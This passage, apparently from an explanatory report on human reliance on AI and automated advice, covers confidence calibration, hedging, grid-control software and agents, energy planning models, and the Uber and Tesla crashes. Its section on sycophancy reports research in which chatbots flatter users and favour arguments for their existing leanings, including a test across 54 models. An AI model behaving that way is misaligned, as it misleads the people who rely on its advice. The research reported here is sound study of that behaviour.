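| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Switched from a wrong first answer to right advice | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Final accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, but mostly by getting people to follow the software. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 0.70, so people with the chatbot gained almost nothing from their own judgement. They still rated its explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard's. The gap between chatbot and dashboard is less certain than the gap between either one and no explanation, because the groups were small and Nguyen and colleagues tested for differences across all three at once.

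Participants in all three groups recorded their own answers before using the interface. Answering first was therefore not enough to protect people from a persuasive explanation.

In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) had 32 people choose among four targets in a two-storey building under time pressure, with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. The AI's suggestion appeared either on a flat map or, through a headset, in the building itself, as though the wearer could see through the walls. People followed more wrong suggestions with the see-through view, which the researchers had hoped would reduce mental effort and leave more attention for judging the advice. Participants' comments in interviews suggested that targets could look closer than they were and that the realistic display made the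 AI's suggestions more convincing.

The highlighted mazes also reduced effort, by making mistakes easier to find. The headset made it easier to see where the AI was pointing, but this does little to help people decide whether another target would be better.

### What a confidence score can tell

People who can't check every piece of advice need to know which pieces to check. To help them choose, a confidence score must discriminate, which means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Calibration, which means that the scores match the actual rate of being right, isn't enough on its own.

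Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first marks every answer "80%". It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify which 20 answers are wrong. The second marks 50 answers "96%", of which 48 are right, and the other 50 "64%", of which 32 are right. It is also calibrated, and 18 of its 20 mistakes are among the answers marked "64%". A person with time to check only 50 answers would find 18 mistakes by checking those, but only about 10 by checking 50 of the first system's answers.

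The second system can help even someone who has no time to check its answers. Suppose the questions have yes/no answers, and the person is right 70% of the time in both groups. If she follows the answers that are 96% likely to be right and uses her own judgement on the rest, she can expect to get 48 + 35 = 83 right, compared with 80 if she follows the system on every question.

Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. The AI in Bansal's review tasks originally gave poorly calibrated confidence scores, and the researchers corrected them by comparing scores with results on other reviews. Such a correction can lower an exaggerated 99% to a realistic 85%. But it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't help a system that scores its wrong answers as highly as its right ones. Discrimination can also fail in the cases that matter, as it did when the quiz players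 disagreed with their AI agents.

Showing people an AI's confidence score doesn't guarantee that they will use it. One of the ordinary designs in Buçinca's experiment displayed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, and people did no better with this display than without it. In Bansal's experiment, people who saw confidence scores outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone. But no group saw recommendations without scores, so the scores may not have caused the improvement.

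### How sure an answer sounds

Most chatbots don't show a confidence score, so people infer confidence from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked participants to read a model's answer and explanation, then estimate the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

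People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal confidence scores were. Longer explanations made people more confident, but the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the internal scores, people's estimates became more realistic and they told right answers from wrong ones better. Ordinary users can't make this correction because they don't see the scores. The newest model in the study was GPT-4o, from 2024.

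Expressions of doubt help readers only if they appear mainly on answers that are less likely to be right. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and begins half of its answers, chosen at random, with "I'm not sure". On average, 40 of those 50 hedged answers will be right, so a reader who ignores them avoids 10 mistakes but loses 40 right answers. If the chatbot instead hedges 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 15 of its 80 right ones, the same reader avoids 15 mistakes and loses only 15 right answers. Even then, the reader would do better to check the hedged answers than to ignore them.

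In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested the effect of AI expressing uncertainty on 404 people who answered medical questions. When the AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Further analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Hedging can also lead people to reject right answers they would otherwise have accepted, so the net benefit depends on whether the hedges appear mostly on wrong answers or right ones.

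Readers can't yet rely on language models to hedge in the right places. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that models tend to write fluently and confidently even when they invent facts, and that readers may mistake polished style for reliable knowledge. An answer can also be partly right, and a single hedge at the top of a page doesn't show the reader which sentence to doubt.

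### A flattering chatbot and thirty decisions

Chatbots can also mislead people by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. Many have feared that it would push users further towards what they already believed. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 American adults and 30 kinds of decision, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, how to estimate a tax bill and whether to support an economic policy. In most tasks, participants' choices affected how much they or others earned.

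Each participant faced ten of the decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving a lot or a little. For each decision, they then got no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. Conversations lasted up to four minutes, and participants made their final choices afterwards. There were about 10,000 conversations in total.

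The ordinary chatbot favored arguments that supported the user's leaning. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise them than other arguments, and they made up 62% of the arguments in an average conversation. It also tended to agree with users and flatter them in all 30 tasks.

To see how this affected decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's choices vary). The ordinary, flattering chatbot moved people who leaned towards higher choices down by 0.113 standard deviations, and people who leaned towards lower choices up by 0.103. This made choices less polarised on average, shrinking the gap by about 0.22, or roughly a fifth.

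Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that such a chatbot would push choices further apart. Instead, polarisation fell by a statistically detectable amount in ten of the tasks. The only sign of an increase was in a question about how much people would pay for coffee.

Flattery still had an effect. The chatbot with the extra instructions gave 77% of its arguments in support of the user's leaning, and it left the gap about as wide as without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that even a flattering chatbot mentions facts and objections that people have overlooked, and that these usually outweigh the flattery. In the tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which supports this explanation. People could also have discounted some of the praise, as they do with advertisements.

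A smaller gap is not always an improvement. Some decisions, such as how much to give away, have no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether people who moved towards the middle chose better. They felt more certain after talking to the chatbot, but certainty is a poor guide to accuracy. The more flattering chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one did, although it seems to have reduced errors less.

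The decisions were also unfamiliar and had little to do with anyone's identity. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that flattery may do more harm in politics or personal quarrels. They cite a 2025 experiment in which people who had talked to a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a conflict than people who had talked to one designed not to flatter.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, users showed little sign of wanting more flattery. They rated the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and polarisation fell more among people who used AI at least weekly than among others. The suggested opening message told the chatbot which way the user leaned. Someone who asks for the main considerations before revealing her own view gives the chatbot less to agree with, though the experiment did not test whether that leads to better decisions.

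### What developers ask of their chatbots

AI companies have begun to publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It accepts that people may rely on Claude for things they don't want to do themselves, such as writing code, but says it matters whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. It opposes flattery and attempts to increase engagement for its own sake. On contested political questions, it asks Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms and not volunteer its own opinions. Where the evidence is clear, it asks Claude to say so, even if some people won't like it.

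OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised several times in 2025, has similar aims. It asks models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and ranks a confident wrong answer last, below a hedged wrong answer or no answer. It also ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, so hedging every answer would not satisfy it. The document also tells models to avoid sycophancy, to support users' relationships with other people instead of encouraging emotional dependence, and to describe the main positions fairly where people disagree.

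These documents are evidence of what the companies are aiming for, and users can hold the companies to it, but the models may not behave that way. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it and tended to agree with and flatter the user. There has been no significant trend in either direction since 2024.

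Some of those models are older than the current documents, and a reply that mostly supports a sensible plan may be honest. The test also covered only sycophancy. To test calibration, researchers would have to compare how confident a model sounds with how often it is right over many questions. They could test political balance by asking it the same question on behalf of users with opposing views.

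### A checklist

Someone who has to act on a piece of advice today can't run an experiment on it, but she can ask four questions.

- How has the system done on similar cases? The record should cover the same kind of answer under similar conditions. A good record on ordinary weekday demand is weak evidence about a holiday in a heatwave. If the system gives confidence scores, past results should also show how often its answers were right at each level.
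- Is there a cheap check that doesn't depend on the advice? She could read a second gauge, phone the steelworks or look up the legal deadline on the court's website. Asking the same chatbot to explain itself is not an independent check, and a second chatbot may have learned the same mistake.
- What would each kind of error cost? The more a miss costs compared with a false alarm, the sooner she should act on a doubtful warning. She can sometimes reduce the cost of an error by taking a smaller step first, such as sending an engineer to look before she disconnects a line.
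- What would show that the advice is wrong? It is best to settle this before reading the explanation, since a fluent argument can make almost any fact seem to fit. If a program warns that a transformer is overheating, a normal reading from a separate thermometer would count against it. If she can't think of anything that would show the advice to be wrong in time, she has only the system's record to go on.

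## What should grid operators and energy planners leave to algorithms?

The grid operator in the earlier examples works in the control room of a transmission system operator, the company that runs a country's or region's high-voltage network. As van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, she has to keep every line below its thermal limit, voltage within a safe range, and generation equal to demand.

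Congestion occurs when the power flowing through a line or transformer approaches or exceeds its limit. An overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground, and automatic protection may disconnect it. Operators can't choose the route electricity takes. When one line disconnects, its power spreads over the others and may overload them too, so a local fault can grow into a blackout. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any single line or transformer, a rule known as N-1. If two identical lines share a load, each should normally carry no more than half its capacity, so that either could carry the whole load if the other failed.

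The cheapest remedy is to reroute power by changing the connections inside substations. Operators can also pay power stations to change their output (redispatch) or temporarily give up some of the grid's backup. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes a "last time to decide" for each remedy, which is the deadline minus the time the remedy takes. If protection will disconnect a line in 20 minutes, the operator has 15 minutes to choose a switching action that takes five, but it is already too late to start redispatch that takes 30.

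### Too many ways to connect a substation

Lines, generators and customers connect to a substation through metal conductors called busbars. A switch called a coupler joins two busbars, and opening it splits the substation in two and changes the surrounding power flows. If each of N of these elements can connect to either busbar, there are up to 2^N arrangements, as *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, so ten elements give up to 1,024. Some of these are mirror images of each other and some are unsafe, but the number multiplies with each additional substation.

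Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) counted the options for part of the Dutch grid in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*. On one very congested day, each hour had between 19,590 and 39,180 possible layouts, which gives about 10^106 possible plans for the full 24 hours. Experienced operators rely on layouts they remember working before and test a few in a simulator, so they may miss a better one.

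This search has most of the features that favour algorithms. The physical laws are known, line loading can be measured, and a simulator can check each layout.

### Predicting, proposing and switching

Control room software can forecast tomorrow's demand and generation (increasingly with help from AI weather models), recommend a response, or operate the switches itself. A forecasting error does no harm until someone acts on it, and an operator can still reject a bad recommendation, but a switching error takes effect at once.

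Some grid actions have been automatic for decades. Protective relays disconnect short circuits without human approval because a short circuit can destroy equipment before a person has read the alarm. But a relay applies a narrow rule to a few local measurements, while software that chose the grid layout for a whole region would make a much broader decision, with effects far from the switch.

### GridOptions

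TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, has one of the first AI-based tools that recommend switching plans in a real control room. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues described its first version in *GridOptions Tool* (2024). It covers nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where cheap land has attracted many solar parks. Each evening, operators check whether the grid will be secure the next day, and the tool helps them deal with any congestion they find.

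Its inputs are TenneT's model of the grid, the limits of the equipment, and forecasts of how much power will enter and leave at each point. The optimisation has five aims:

- low loading with all equipment in service
- low loading after any single failure
- few moments in the day at which anyone has to switch
- few open couplers
- little switching from one layout to the next.

The last three matter because a complicated plan gives operators more work and more chances to make a mistake. The program first calculates the flows for every permitted layout with a fast approximation. It keeps layouts that stay within the limits for many hours in a row, then links them into plans for the whole day. To compare plans, it adds up their costs with a weight for each aim:

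cost of a plan = w₁ × loading + w₂ × number of switching moments + …

Suppose plan A lowers the highest loading to 95% with one switching moment, and plan B lowers it to 85% with four. If each switching moment counts as much as 2 points of loading, A totals 95 + 2 = 97 and B totals 85 + 8 = 93, so B is better. At 5 points each, A totals 100 and B totals 105, so A is better. Physics doesn't determine which weight is right, so the program draws many sets of weights at random, finds the best plans for each, and picks about 20 to 30 that differ in the substations they use and the aims they serve best. A slower, more accurate simulation then checks these plans.

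The operator sees a table with a row of hours for each plan. It shows the highest loading in each hour, with and without a failure, and the number of substations to change. Yellow and red mark the hours when loading exceeds warning levels. She can open a plan to see which lines are overloaded and which switches she would have to move. The table also includes the default plan, with all couplers closed, which operators prefer whenever it is safe. She makes the choice, and she may have information that the program lacked when it ran.

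In the first deployment, TenneT's tool tested a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast. TenneT did not give operators new plans every evening because the full calculation took too long and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. Staff would run the full search separately on past days and update the shortlist perhaps once a month, after going through the new plans with the operators.

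Viebahn and colleagues reported that fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%, and that the tool's plans were better than those operators often considered. These are early results from the tool's own developers, who left a systematic analysis of many congested days for a later article.

The 2026 study shows that even a perfect search leaves operators with many plans to choose from. Groeneveld and colleagues grouped consecutive hours with the same layout into blocks. Because a day has only 300 possible blocks, they could find every best trade-off within set limits on complexity, which took less than three minutes once the flows were known. For the congested day, they found 83 trade-offs, each of which improves on each of the others in at least one respect. One plan kept the highest loading after a failure to about 80%, compared with 144% under the default layout,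 but it required five switching moments and never used the default layout. A search method that imitates evolution found no plan below 100%, so operators who relied on it could have concluded that switching alone wouldn't solve the problem.

The study covers a single day, uses simplified physics and treats the forecasts as exact. "Best" therefore means best if tomorrow goes as predicted.

### What eight users can show

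In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. Each operator completed 11 small tasks in the control room and filled in a questionnaire about trust and acceptance. Three of them then did some broader tasks and rated workload and usability.

| Measure | Operators | Score (0 to 100) |
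|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust and acceptance | 8 | 69 |
| Usability | 3 | 92 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |

All eight operators finished the tasks. Four needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings at the end, and two asked for help more often. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but thought AI could help in their work.

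The workload score of zero may be too favorable, because two of the three operators who gave it were chosen for doing especially well in the first tasks. They also gave it after exploring the tool in a quiet session, so it is weak evidence of what the workload would be on a night with several overloads at once.

The study included every user, so it describes that group fully, but it is a weak basis for predictions about future users or other control rooms. If eight people each attempt a task once and nobody fails, the true failure rate p for people like them could still be fairly high, because the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)⁸, stays above 5% until p reaches about 31%.

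The study also never showed the operators a poor recommendation, as the paper acknowledges. It describes GridOptions as a form of Tim Miller's "evaluative AI" and argues that this approach reduces over-reliance and under-reliance, but the study measured neither. Unlike in Miller's proposal, the software picks the options that the operator compares. An operator may choose well among 20 plans without noticing that they all depend on a wrong forecast.

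Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, reports on two half-shifts in a TenneT control room. During one, the loading of a line rose to 110% and then 120%, although the forecast had shown no congestion. The senior operator tested two switching options in a simulator, but neither would have relieved the line enough. Redispatch was too slow, so he isolated a section of the grid, which relieved the line but left that section without its usual backup. He then arranged redispatch and looked for the cause, which was a power producer generating 70 megawatts after declaring that it would generate none.

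GridOptions plans from the same kind of forecasts, which would not have shown this overload. The operator found the error by comparing the declared output with live measurements. Koster found that operators routinely cross-check their systems before acting, partly because they are responsible for the decision, and that this takes them a lot of time. Software could do much of that comparing and alert them when a producer departs from its schedule.

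### Agents that keep a simulated grid running

Researchers have also trained software to control a grid by itself. In reinforcement learning, a program, or agent, tries actions in a simulator and learns from rewards which ones work. In 2019, the French transmission system operator RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions for such agents. The agent can change the grid every five simulated minutes, and a run ends early if the grid collapses.

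*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes the winner of a 2022 grid-control competition. On a simulated grid with 118 substations, an agent that combined switching with redispatch had a survival rate of 82%, compared with 75% for redispatch alone, and cut the cost of redispatch by 60%. The researchers expected smaller savings in a real grid.

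More recent agents do better, at least on a small grid. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, compared several on a grid with 14 substations and runs of 28 simulated days:

| Agent | Average share of the run survived |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10.5% |
| Learns fast reactions to the current state | 91.8% |
| Looks ahead by simulating sequences of actions | 92.8% |
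| Looks ahead, with a simpler reward for survival | 98.4% |

The best agent looked ahead much as chess programs do. It received a simple reward for keeping the grid running, which worked better than rewards designed to balance several goals. It also relied on rules written by people, such as taking no action until a line is close to its limit. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is not enough by itself.

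The 98.4% survival figure is an average over runs. If the failed runs collapsed halfway through on average, about 3% of all runs ended in collapse, or roughly one collapse every two and a half years of operation. The test is deliberately hard, since the grid lasts only about three days without intervention. Still, no country would accept blackouts that often, and researchers would need to simulate many more years to show that an agent fails far less often.

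A control room also differs from the simulator in ways that a higher score doesn't resolve. Real networks are larger, with thousands of nodes. A simulated switch moves at once, but a Dutch operator has to coordinate with staff on site before moving a real one, because someone may be working nearby. An agent rewarded only for keeping the grid running isn't penalized for wearing out equipment or choosing a layout that no operator understands.

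Wrong forecasts can also make switching actions harmful. Fuxjäger and colleagues planned actions for one forecast and tested them on four others, including one in which all wind farms produced 10% less than expected. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a few made overloads much worse than doing nothing would have. An operator who knew only the average result would approve the harmful actions too, so operators need to see how each action performs if the forecast is wrong.

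In the same paper, the researchers also adapted their agent to advise an operator. It produces a ranked list of actions within three seconds, and the operator tests them in a simulation and confirms one. This leaves her time to check the actions, but she also needs to be able to find out why the agent ranks one above another. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) treats interpretability as a separate problem from performance, since an agent can do well on a benchmark and still give advice that no operator can audit. LLMs are at an earlier stage. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a first step towards agents that turn an engineer's request into simulation runs and summarise the results. Its requirements include traceable steps and human oversight.

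### An hour and a half without alarms

A control room can also fail because a much simpler program stops working and nobody notices. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The official *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) traced the start to FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio.

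FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped shortly after 2:14 p.m. without any warning to the operators. At 3:05, a high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected, although it was carrying less than half its rated load. Two more lines touched trees and disconnected at 3:32 and 3:41. None of these failures set off an alarm, so the operators assumed the grid was in order, even when neighbouring companies phoned to report trouble. Technicians had restarted a failed server at 3:08, but they didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

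The regional coordinator should have provided a second check, but an analyst there, while fixing a fault, had turned off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the state of the grid and forgotten to turn them back on. A fourth major line failed just before 4:06, and the blackout spread across the region within minutes. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed could have prevented the blackout, but the operators believed nothing was wrong and had no reason to take such a drastic step.

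The investigators also blamed overgrown trees, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own network and weak support from the regional coordinators. Working alarms might not have been enough to prevent the blackout. But the operators made an error of omission, as students did in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator.

Silence is good news only if the alarm system is working, and a long silence is itself a reason to doubt that. Suppose a working system produces six alarms an hour on average, most of them minor, at random times. The chance of a whole hour without one is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. If there was a 0.1% chance that the software had stopped before the hour began, the chance after an hour of silence is

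0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0025) ≈ 0.29

The operator should now think there is a 29% chance that the alarms have failed. Few people would make this calculation during a busy shift, and they shouldn't need to. A separate program can send a test signal through the alarm system every minute and warn the operators if it doesn't arrive. The same precaution makes sense for a forecasting or planning tool, which can keep displaying yesterday's results after its data feed has stopped.

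### How an energy model recommends a plan

Planners who decide what to build over the next 30 years also use optimisation. An energy system model contains the costs and limits of power stations, storage and lines, and searches for the combination that meets demand at the lowest total cost:

total cost = sum over all years t of (investment in year t + running costs in year t) / (1 + r)^t

The plan must supply enough electricity in every period and stay within any emissions limit. The discount rate r sets how much less a cost counts for each year it lies in the future.

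A small example shows how much depends on r. Suppose a wind farm and a gas plant would supply the same amount of useful electricity for 25 years, with costs in millions of euros:

| | Wind farm | Gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 1,500 | 500 |
| Running costs per year | 20 | 90 |
| Total cost at a 3% discount rate | 1,848 | 2,067 |
| Total cost at an 8% discount rate | 1,713 | 1,461 |

At a discount rate of 3%, the model recommends the wind farm. At 8%, it recommends the gas plant, because most of the plant's costs are for fuel in later years, and a higher rate gives those costs less weight. The recommendation changes at just under 5%. The choice of rate depends partly on facts, such as what investors charge for a loan, and partly on a value judgement about how much weight to give people who will pay the bills or breathe the air decades from now.

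Costs the modeller leaves out have a similar effect. If the gas plant's pollution does more than about €24 million of damage a year, the wind farm is cheaper even at 8%. A model that omits this damage treats it as zero. Many models also leave out what a new power line does to a landscape or how long local opposition will delay the line.

*Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) used a model to find the cheapest path for the United Kingdom's electricity system from 1990 to 2014 and compared it with what the country did. The actual path cost between 9% and 23% more, depending on assumptions about technology, costs, demand and the discount rate. The cheapest path was therefore a poor prediction of what would happen.

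Some of the gap may come from surprises that no planner could have foreseen in 1990, and some may have paid for benefits the model didn't count, so the gap doesn't measure waste. But the result does mean that a government shouldn't read the cheapest plan as a forecast, and that a plan that costs slightly more deserves as much attention.

Modellers can search for such plans deliberately. They first find the lowest cost, C, then allow a small increase, such as 5%, and ask a different question:

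minimise onshore wind capacity, subject to total cost ≤ 1.05 × C

Optimizing for other goals, such as the fewest new power lines or the least imported energy, while keeping the cost near the minimum shows how far a plan can change for little extra money. Neumann and Brown (2021) did this for a fully renewable European electricity system in *The near-optimal feasible space of a renewable power system model*. Spending 0.5% more than the minimum cost allowed a wide range of investments. But every plan within 10% of the minimum needed onshore or offshore wind power, some hydrogen storage and a stronger grid.

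Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2022) extended the approach to the whole European energy system, including heating, transport and industry. They found 441 fossil-free designs with comparable costs. The cost differences between such plans are often smaller than the uncertainty about what a battery or a heat pump will cost in 2040, so a model can't reliably identify the cheapest. It can show what the plans have in common, and planners can rely on that part of the advice most. Even a 10% margin may be too narrow, because the UK's actual path cost up to 23% more than the minimum.

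A set of near-optimal plans also changes what people argue about. If a region objects to wind turbines on its hills and planners have only the single cheapest plan, they can reply that the model requires them. With several plans to compare, the region can see what it would cost to build the turbines offshore, and who would have to accept new power lines instead.

### Who should decide what

An operator can soon check how a switching plan worked and can usually reverse it, whereas a government waits decades for the results of an energy plan and can't easily move a power station. These differences, together with speed and the need for value judgements, suggest the following division:

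| Task | Who should decide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a short circuit | Software, by fixed rules | People are too slow, and the measurement is simple |
| Forecasting demand and screening layouts | Software, with regular checks against results | There are too many cases for people, and errors soon show |
| Choosing a switching plan | An operator, with advice from software | She may know facts that the forecast lacks, and usually has time to check |
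| Choosing whom to cut off in an emergency | An operator or software, following priorities set in public beforehand | There is no time to debate whether a hospital matters more than a factory |
| Choosing among national energy plans | Elected governments, with models showing the options | The plans distribute costs and benefits differently, and feedback takes decades |

The boundary between advice and automation can move. An operator might reasonably let software carry out a routine switching action that she has approved many times, provided that the action is reversible, the software has been tested with wrong forecasts and failed sensors, and she would notice if it stopped working. Better software won't make the decision in the last row of the table suitable for automation, because a more accurate model still can't determine how much a landscape is worth.

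In the United States, control room rules mostly cover results and procedures, whatever software a utility uses. Reliability standards became mandatory after the 2003 blackout, and one now requires transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies staff when the alarm software fails. An AI tool that recommends switching actions has to fit within these standards, but they were not written to test the quality of its advice. State commissions, which regulate electricity prices and local service, could also develop rules. Arizona's commission has an inquiry under way in 2026 into how utilities use AI. An inquiry can lead to rules, but it doesn't by itself require a utility to show how its software performs when the forecast is wrong.

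## When should drivers, controllers and transport planners overrule the machine?

A grid operator usually has a few minutes to test a switching plan before she accepts or rejects it. In transport, the time to decide ranges from about a second for a driver in a moving car to several years for a railway planner. The less time people have, the more they depend on what designers and managers did beforehand to make an override possible.

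### Seconds: supervising a car

A car with partial automation steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, but the driver has to watch the road and take over if it makes a mistake. Engineers call this Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, although at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when asked. A Level 2 system acts without waiting for approval, and the driver overrides it by braking or turning the wheel.

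Supervising such a car can be harder than driving it. A driver brakes when she sees a hazard, but a supervisor also has to work out whether the car has detected it. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and an obstacle appears 100 metres ahead. Hard braking takes about 48 metres, so the supervisor has 52 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to notice the obstacle and react. If she waits one second to see whether the car will brake, she has 0.9 seconds left. If she never waits, she'll often override a car that was about to brake. This assumes she is looking at the road, but people tend to stop checking a system that rarely fails.

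### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system and employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

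| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will enter the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
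| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer away, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out where she was going. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms. They expected the operator to deal with real emergencies during that second, but the system gave her no signal that it had begun. When the alert sounded, the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian and would have needed about 18 metres to stop, even with immediate full braking.

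The operator had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had also removed several other safeguards. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. In a later track test that recreated the crash, a standard Volvo with these features either missed the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber's cars had driven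 this route about 50,000 times, so an operator could easily have come to expect an uneventful trip.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety as a contributing factor. The operator broke a clear rule, but the company had relied almost entirely on one person's attention to protect against mistakes by unfinished software. When Uber resumed testing, it put two operators in each car, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing operators' inattention before they test on public roads.

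### Tesla's drivers

Uber's operator was a paid employee with special training, but most people who supervise an automated car are ordinary owners. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated how owners used Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic.

In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA reported that it had examined 956 Tesla crashes and set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. Of the other 467, 145 happened when a car left a slippery road. In another 111, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident. Cruise control could stay on when this happened, so the car could keep its speed with nobody steering. In the remaining 211, the front of the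 Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal, and they killed 14 people.

A companion document, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), reports how long the hazard was visible before 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, two to five seconds in 42 and less than two seconds in 8. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Drivers crashed even though they had satisfied Tesla's checks that they were paying attention.

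NHTSA also found that the design discouraged drivers from staying involved in the driving. Autopilot's steering switched off when a driver corrected it by hand, while the other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed automatically. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" might lead people to expect too much of the system, and concluded that Tesla had combined a capable system with weak checks on the driver. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve the warnings, and NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

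These figures show that many drivers failed to intervene when they had time, but not how often supervision fails, because drivers who avoided a crash by taking over don't appear in the data. The figures also don't show whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. Tesla's cars mostly report crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record.

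The regulator now has similar concerns about Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that still requires supervision. According to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, NHTSA has expanded an investigation to more than 3.2 million cars after finding evidence that FSD can fail to warn drivers in time when fog or glare affects its cameras. Even an attentive driver may not know that the cameras are no longer detecting what she can see. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three further deadly crashes from federal records. The records list Autopilot or FSD as engaged, but this doesn't establish that either system caused the crash, and redactions limit what the public can learn.

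### A jury divides the fault

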